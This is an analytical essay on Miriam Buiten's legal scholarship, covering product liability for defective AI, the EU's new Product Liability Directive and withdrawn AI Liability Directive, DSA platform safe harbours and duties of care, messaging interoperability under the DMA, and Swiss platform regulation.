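Under product liability, the victim must show that the product was defective. Buiten (2024), in *Product liability for defective AI*, argued that the definition of a defect therefore determines how much responsibility falls on the producer and how much on the user. Product liability works like strict liability if courts find a defect after almost any accident, but like negligence or no liability at all if victims can rarely prove one.

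She distinguished seven sources of product harm and chose the liability rule for each based on which party has more control over the risk and understands it better.

| Source of harm | Lawnmower example | Who should bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing flaw | One mower leaves the factory with a loose blade | Producer, under strict liability |
| Inherent risk that buyers cannot easily judge | The mower sometimes fails to detect a child | Producer, under strict liability, if the risk is significant |
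| Defective design | The whole model steers badly on slopes | Producer, under a rule close to negligence |
| Inherent risk that buyers can see | The blades are sharp | User |
| Occasional accident | A pebble flies up, and no safer design exists | User |
| Wear and tear | The owner never replaces a worn part | User |
| Misuse | The owner lifts the running mower to trim a hedge | User, unless the producer could foresee this and prevent it cheaply |

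AI shifts many cases from manufacturing defects to design defects. A factory may assemble one mower badly, but every copy of the mower's software is the same, so an error in the training data or decision rules affects them all. In the United States, courts apply something close to strict liability to manufacturing defects but usually require victims of a bad design to show that a reasonable alternative existed. As design defects become more common, victims there will more often have to meet this harder test.

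The EU uses a consumer-expectation test for every kind of defect, under which a product must offer the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Buiten objects that people do not yet know what to expect from AI. The test becomes very demanding if they trust it too much, while a producer can meet the test with a poor product if they distrust it. The test also gives little weight to the failure rates proposed in the 2021 report, since courts have held that people may reasonably expect more safety than a product statistically provides.

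The main alternative is the American risk-utility test, which compares the cost of a safer design with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a radar costing €200 per car would prevent €500 of expected harm. A car without it is defective under this test, but would not be if the radar cost €900. In a draft of *Product Liability for Defective AI*, Buiten (2023) proposed a risk-utility test based on the design of the AI system. In the published version, she still considers it better suited to AI, but also describes its limits. There may be no safer design to compare with. A producer may also avoid looking for one, because its research could be used as evidence that it knew of a way to reduce the risk.

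The line between use and misuse also becomes less clear. People who only watch a machine tend to lose concentration and may not be ready to take over. Buiten argued that courts should ask whether the producer could have foreseen this and designed against it, for instance with alerts for inattentive drivers. Marketing matters too, since a name such as "Autopilot" can lead drivers to expect more than the system can do. A producer should not escape liability merely because the user could have overridden the system. But she also warned against requiring supervision that is not needed for safety, since a program saves doctors little time if they must recheck every scan.

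To make this more predictable, she wanted courts to rely more on safety standards and certification. A regulator with specialist staff can weigh the costs and benefits of a design in advance, and a judge can then use the result. But the trio argued with good reason in their 2021 report that certification should not exempt a firm from liability, because the firm usually knows more than the certifier and an exemption would give it a stronger incentive to hide problems. The delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules also leaves courts with fewer standards to use for now.

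*Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022) agrees with much of this. Li, Faure and Havu also start from incentives and want an operator's liability to depend on its degree of control, sector by sector. But they leave open whether developers should be covered by product liability law or a separate strict liability regime, and they cite scholars who would drop the requirement of a defect. Without that requirement, the tumour patient would not have to show that missing one tumour made the program defective, but the producer would pay even for errors that no reasonable design could avoid. Buiten and her co-authors thought this would place too much of the burden on producers, who would respond by no longer marketing their products as fully autonomous.

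### What the EU adopted

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a new Product Liability Directive and an AI Liability Directive, which dealt with fault-based claims under national law. The EU adopted the Product Liability Directive in October 2024. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

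| Issue | 2021 report | 2022 proposals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Count it as a product | Yes | Yes, except free and open-source software supplied non-commercially |
| Updates and learning | Take them into account | Yes | Yes, including missing safety updates within the producer's control |
| Defect | Possibly judge by overall failure rate | Expectation test with more factors | Expectation test, or failure to provide the safety that the law requires |
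| Proof against producers | Lower standard, with disclosure | Disclosure and presumptions | Disclosure and presumptions |
| Operators | Strict liability only in some sectors; easier proof elsewhere | Fault-based, with disclosure and a presumption of causation | Withdrawn, so national law applies |

According to Buiten's University of St.Gallen page, the proposals incorporated many of the report's suggestions. The proposals and the report agree on software, updates and proof, but this is weak evidence that the report influenced the proposals. A Commission expert group had already recommended in 2019 that software should count as a product, and in 2020 the European Parliament asked for a review of "product", "defect" and the burden of proof. Commission officials also took part in discussions of the report, so the Commission may have influenced the report too. Adoption of the report's failure-rate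 test would have been stronger evidence, but the proposals did not include it. Buiten regretted that the Commission had kept the expectation test without settling whether courts may weigh risk against utility.

She also reported criticism of the new rules on proof. The legal scholars Duffourc and Gerke argued that victims would still be unlikely to win when harm arose purely from a system's opaque reasoning. The final directive lets a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the victim must still show that a defect is likely. The patient might be able to show this if the program missed tumours unusually often, but she would probably lose if it performed as well as its competitors and missed only hers.

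Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers products placed on the market after that date, so the 1985 rules will still apply to older systems. It provides compensation for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for discrimination alone. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring program therefore cannot claim under it and has to rely on national law and anti-discrimination rules.

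The debate over a separate liability regime for AI has continued since the withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the European Parliament, argued for a special rule of strict liability, which Buiten and her co-authors wanted to limit to particular sectors.

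## What does she want from the law on online platforms and digital markets?

Buiten thinks an online platform should keep its protection from lawsuits over users' posts only if it takes proper care to deal with illegal material. EU law instead gives platforms a long list of duties, enforces these with fines and leaves the protection almost as it was in 2000. On competition, she and two co-authors would in some cases make dominant platforms open parts of their software to outside firms, but advised against forcing rival messaging services to connect.

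### The hosting safe harbour

Suppose a trader sells counterfeit shoes on an online marketplace. The shoemaker can sue the trader, but the trader may be anonymous or live on another continent, so the shoemaker would rather sue the marketplace. The EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 usually prevented this. Its hosting safe harbour shielded a platform from liability for users' illegal content unless the platform knew of it and failed to act. The directive also barred governments from making platforms monitor everything they store.

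The safe harbour can only exempt a marketplace from liability. A marketplace that ignores a warning about the shoes loses that exemption, but the shoemaker must still show that national law makes the marketplace liable.

The EU's Court of Justice reserved the liability shield for platforms with a passive, technical role. A marketplace that optimises the ranking of offers may count as active and lose it. Buiten (2021), in *The Digital Services Act*, doubted that this distinction still makes sense, since platforms now sort and promote content to hold users' attention and sell advertising. The distinction could also discourage marketplaces from searching for counterfeits on their own initiative, because doing so might make them look active and lose the shield.

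### What the DSA added

The Digital Services Act (DSA) took over the safe harbour from the directive, as DLA Piper's *What is the Digital Services Act?* (2023) explains, and has applied in full since 17 February 2024. Its new duties increase with a service's reach:

- Every hosting service must let people report illegal content and must give reasons when it removes something.
- Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public, must handle complaints about removals, give priority to reports from approved expert bodies and suspend repeat offenders. Small firms are mostly exempt.
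- The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess and reduce the risks their services create, for example to elections, and pay for a yearly independent audit.

Platforms open to minors must also protect minors' privacy and safety. In March 2025, Buiten co-authored CERRE papers on protecting minors under the DSA, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Welcome to the Homepage of Miriam Buiten*.

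Fines can reach 6 per cent of a company's annual turnover. The Act also has a "Good Samaritan" clause, so a platform does not lose the shield merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content. Buiten had called for such a clause but found the proposed wording too narrow. She cited an example from the legal scholar Aleksandra Kuczerawy, in which a moderator trained to spot one kind of illegality reviews a video and misses another kind. A court could still hold that the platform knew, or should have known, that the video was illegal.

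### Why fines do little for the victim

Buiten's main objection is that the DSA moves platforms' responsibility out of liability law and into regulation. Suppose a platform's reporting button fails for a month, and a woman loses her job because she cannot get a false accusation taken down. A regulator can fine the platform, but the fine does not go to her. If she sues over the post, the platform can reply that it did not know about the accusation because it never received her report.

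In the 2021 article, Buiten suggested that a platform that breaches its DSA duties should lose the safe harbour, which protects it from liability for users' illegal content. The duties would then work as a common European standard of care. She thought losing the safe harbour might also deter platforms more than fines, which in competition cases have often been well below the maximum.

The European Commission had considered and rejected this option, because it expected a heavy burden on public authorities and more legal uncertainty for companies. Another obstacle was that liability law is mostly national. Buiten replied that the EU had already adopted liability rules in other fields, such as antitrust damages.

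Her article dealt with the Commission's 2020 proposal, and the final Act partly addresses the objection. Article 54 lets users seek compensation for losses that a platform causes by breaching its DSA duties, so the woman may have a claim over the broken button if she uses the platform. In the University of St.Gallen's *Holding social media platforms accountable*, which appeared after the Act took full effect, Buiten still said that platforms would pay fines while injured users would not benefit. That is too strong, but her criticism holds better for people harmed on a platform they do not use, and for harm not caused by a breach of the DSA.

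Her own proposal also needs a limit. A platform that publishes its yearly transparency report late should not become liable for a false accusation that a punctual report would not have prevented. Courts would have to ask whether the neglected duty was related to the harm.

### Waiting for a report, or acting first

In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook. The company said no user had reported the video during the broadcast. That is a good defence under the safe harbour, because a platform has no duty to remove a video it does not know about. Buiten considers this defence clearly inadequate. She wants the law to require platforms to act against illegal content before anyone reports it, though she accepts that they will never stop all of it.

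Such a duty would probably have done more to limit copies of the video than to stop the live broadcast. Facebook's automated systems did not recognise the attack, and a legal duty alone cannot make software do so. But once a platform has identified a video, it can block matching uploads without waiting for someone to report them. A court applying a duty of care would have to ask what better tools or more staff could have achieved at a reasonable cost.

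### How much care is enough?

In *Rethinking Liability Rules for Online Hosting Platforms* (working paper 2019, journal article 2020), Buiten, de Streel and Peitz began by asking what platforms would do without any liability. A marketplace has reason to fight fraud because cheated buyers leave. Platforms have less reason to stop a sale of exotic animals that suits both buyer and seller, or to remove hate speech when the victims are not their customers, so liability matters most when the harm falls on outsiders.

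Their ideal rule was a form of negligence. The care required would depend on how serious the harm is, what prevention costs, who can detect the problem and how much good the platform does. Platforms would have to do more about terrorist content than about counterfeit shoes, since a shoemaker can look for fakes and report them. They rejected strict liability because it would give platforms too much of the job of policing the internet and risk censorship. They also rejected complete immunity because it would give platforms no reason to cooperate.

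As with AI, Buiten and her co-authors asked who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, but the answer is less simple for platforms. The shoemaker may be best at spotting a fake, yet only the marketplace can take the offer down, and the shoemaker's costs depend on how easy the marketplace makes reporting. Buiten and her co-authors therefore wanted platforms to give others the means to help prevent harm.

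They thought a European negligence rule was politically unfeasible, so they proposed keeping the safe harbour for platforms that have an effective system for detecting and removing illegal material. The system would include simple reporting tools and, except in urgent cases, a chance for the uploader to object before removal. People would check automated decisions where mistakes would be especially harmful.

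Small platforms could struggle to pay for this. A filter costing €10 million a year adds one cent per upload for a platform with a billion uploads, but €10 for one with a million. Buiten and her co-authors wanted large platforms to share their detection technology and suggested considering an exemption for start-ups.

Buiten's position has since become stricter. The 2019 paper proposed encouraging platforms to search for illegal material, but in later comments she calls for requiring them to do so. Her forthcoming book for Oxford University Press is *Beyond Safe Harbours: A Duty of Care in Platform Liability*.

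### The danger to lawful speech

A platform that has to pay for illegal posts may remove lawful ones to be safe. Suppose a post has a 20 per cent chance of being illegal. If it is illegal, leaving it up will cost the platform €1,000 in compensation for the victims. If it is lawful, removing it deprives its author and readers of something worth €500. The platform loses only €10 in advertising by removing the post.

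On average, leaving the post up costs the platform €200, so it removes the post, which destroys €400 of value to prevent €200 of harm. A negligence rule reduces the pressure to remove posts if courts excuse mistakes made despite taking care, but platforms may still remove too much if they cannot predict what a court will consider careful.

In *Systemic Duties of Care and Intermediary Liability* (2020), Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform law at Stanford, raised a different problem. She pointed out that platforms usually lose their immunity when they know about or control illegal content, and that a duty to monitor users' posts gives them more knowledge and control. A victim could argue that a platform that filters posts controls them much as a newspaper editor does, and the platform would answer that it was legally required to filter.

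If the court agrees with the victim, the platform becomes liable because it obeyed the law. If the court agrees with the platform, some victims who can win today will lose. A plaintiff in an Estonian case against the news site Delfi has already successfully used its filter for hateful words as evidence that the site controlled its readers' comments.

Keller predicted that legislators who addressed the problem would make immunity conditional on meeting the duty of care, and would leave courts and regulators to work out the details. Buiten's 2021 proposal comes close to this. It solves part of the problem by dropping the test of whether a platform is active, so filtering would no longer count against a platform. But it is still unclear whether a platform "knows" about an illegal post that its software scanned and wrongly approved. Keller expected little trouble from better reporting systems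 and much more from compulsory monitoring, which Buiten now supports.

Buiten tells critics who fear for free expression that the DSA is no danger to it "because it doesn't require legal content to be removed". Disinformation is often lawful, and she says the DSA requires openness about its risks without telling platforms which lawful posts to allow. This answers one of Keller's worries, that British plans at the time covered "harmful" as well as illegal content. Buiten also commented on disinformation for the news site Euractiv in February 2026.

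The reply does not deal with lawful posts that platforms remove by mistake, although Buiten and colleagues had warned about this. The risk of such mistakes is also a reason to keep the DSA as it stands, because a duty to search for illegal content would require many more judgements about which posts are illegal and so create more opportunities for error.

### Should rival messaging apps have to connect?

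Interoperability is the ability of different products to work together. Email is interoperable, so a Gmail user can write to an Outlook user. But someone who prefers the messaging app Signal may still need WhatsApp to reach friends who use only WhatsApp. This makes it hard for a small app to compete, even if it is better.

The CERRE report *Interoperability in Digital Markets* (2022) considers whether the law should make such services connect with each other. Buiten wrote it with Marc Bourreau, an economist at Telecom Paris, and Jan Krämer, a professor of information systems at the University of Passau. They accepted that connection could let a new app reach everyone from its first day and compete on quality or privacy, but they strongly advised against requiring it in markets where services change quickly and people can easily use several at once.

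One reason was that companies must first agree on common features. The mobile phone industry began work on a richer replacement for text messages in 2007 and published a common specification only in 2016. Meanwhile, messaging apps added many features of their own. If only the older features work between apps, people will stay with the largest app to get the rest.

The authors also feared that if messaging apps had to connect with each other, people would stop trying other apps. In a German survey, 73 per cent of messenger users used more than one. Someone who already has both WhatsApp and Signal can easily switch to Signal completely if it becomes much better. A WhatsApp user who can reach Signal users without installing Signal has less reason to try it. Compulsory connection might therefore help small apps survive alongside WhatsApp but make it harder for any of them to replace it.

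This second argument is weaker. Most people in the survey already used several apps, yet WhatsApp was still dominant. Fiona Scott Morton and other economists, whose work the report discusses, preferred interoperability partly because large firms can suppress young rivals before they become a threat. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, was among the CERRE members that supported the project, and the advice suited Meta. The report states that supporters are not responsible for its contents.

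The EU did the opposite. Article 7 of its Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates "gatekeepers" such as Meta, requires dominant messaging services to connect with others on request. Bourreau and Krämer later studied how this obligation affects competition in *Interoperability in Digital Markets* (2023). Article 7 does not cover social networks, which they examined in *Horizontal Interoperability of Social Networking Services* (2026).

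### Opening a dominant platform to other firms

Bourreau and colleagues were more favourable to interoperability between a platform and the products that depend on it. Their example was Microsoft, which at first freely told makers of server software how to connect to Windows. Once it sold server software itself, it stopped sharing this information, and rival products worked less well with Windows. In 2004, the European Commission ordered Microsoft to share it.

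Buiten and her co-authors would have the law intervene only if a gatekeeper competes with firms that need its platform and there is evidence that this leads it to treat them unfairly. A platform that does not compete with these firms usually benefits when they offer good add-ons. Where intervention is justified, outside firms should get the same technical access as the platform's own products. Setting the price is difficult, because cheap access helps new firms but reduces the reward for building a platform. They expected this to take years, while the draft Digital Markets Act allowed six months. They would consider the policy a success if new firms eventually grew strong enough to do without the access.

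Opening a platform can also expose personal data, and a platform may use privacy as an excuse to keep rivals out. The authors suggested licensing outside firms that meet privacy and security standards, and holding the platform's own products to the rules it sets for others. For example, a platform that bans ad blockers from its app store could not build one into its own browser.

*Exploitative Abuses in Digital Markets* (Buiten, 2020) is about the border between competition law and data protection law. A dominant firm commits an exploitative abuse when it takes advantage of its customers, for instance through unfair terms, rather than shutting out competitors. In 2019 Germany's competition authority applied this idea to Facebook, which made people agree to let it combine their data from different sources.

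Users in that position may have no good alternative to Facebook and may not understand what they are agreeing to. Clearer information would not give them an alternative, and more competition might give them one without helping them understand the terms. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a competition authority may take a breach of data protection law into account, but must cooperate with the data protection authorities.

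### Advice for Switzerland

Switzerland is outside the EU and has been preparing its own platform law. Buiten advised it to follow the DSA's main ideas, especially transparency and control for users, without copying all of its bureaucracy. Since platforms already report to European authorities on risks, she thought Switzerland could drop some reporting duties or coordinate them with the EU's. This would save money, but reports written for the EU may not cover Swiss risks, such as disinformation before the referendums the country holds several times a year.

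From October 2025 to February 2026, the Swiss government held a consultation on a draft law for communication platforms and search engines. The draft has not yet become law. Switzerland has also been planning to revise its competition law. Buiten and Peter Hettich, a fellow law professor at St. Gallen, commented on the planned revision in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in March 2025.
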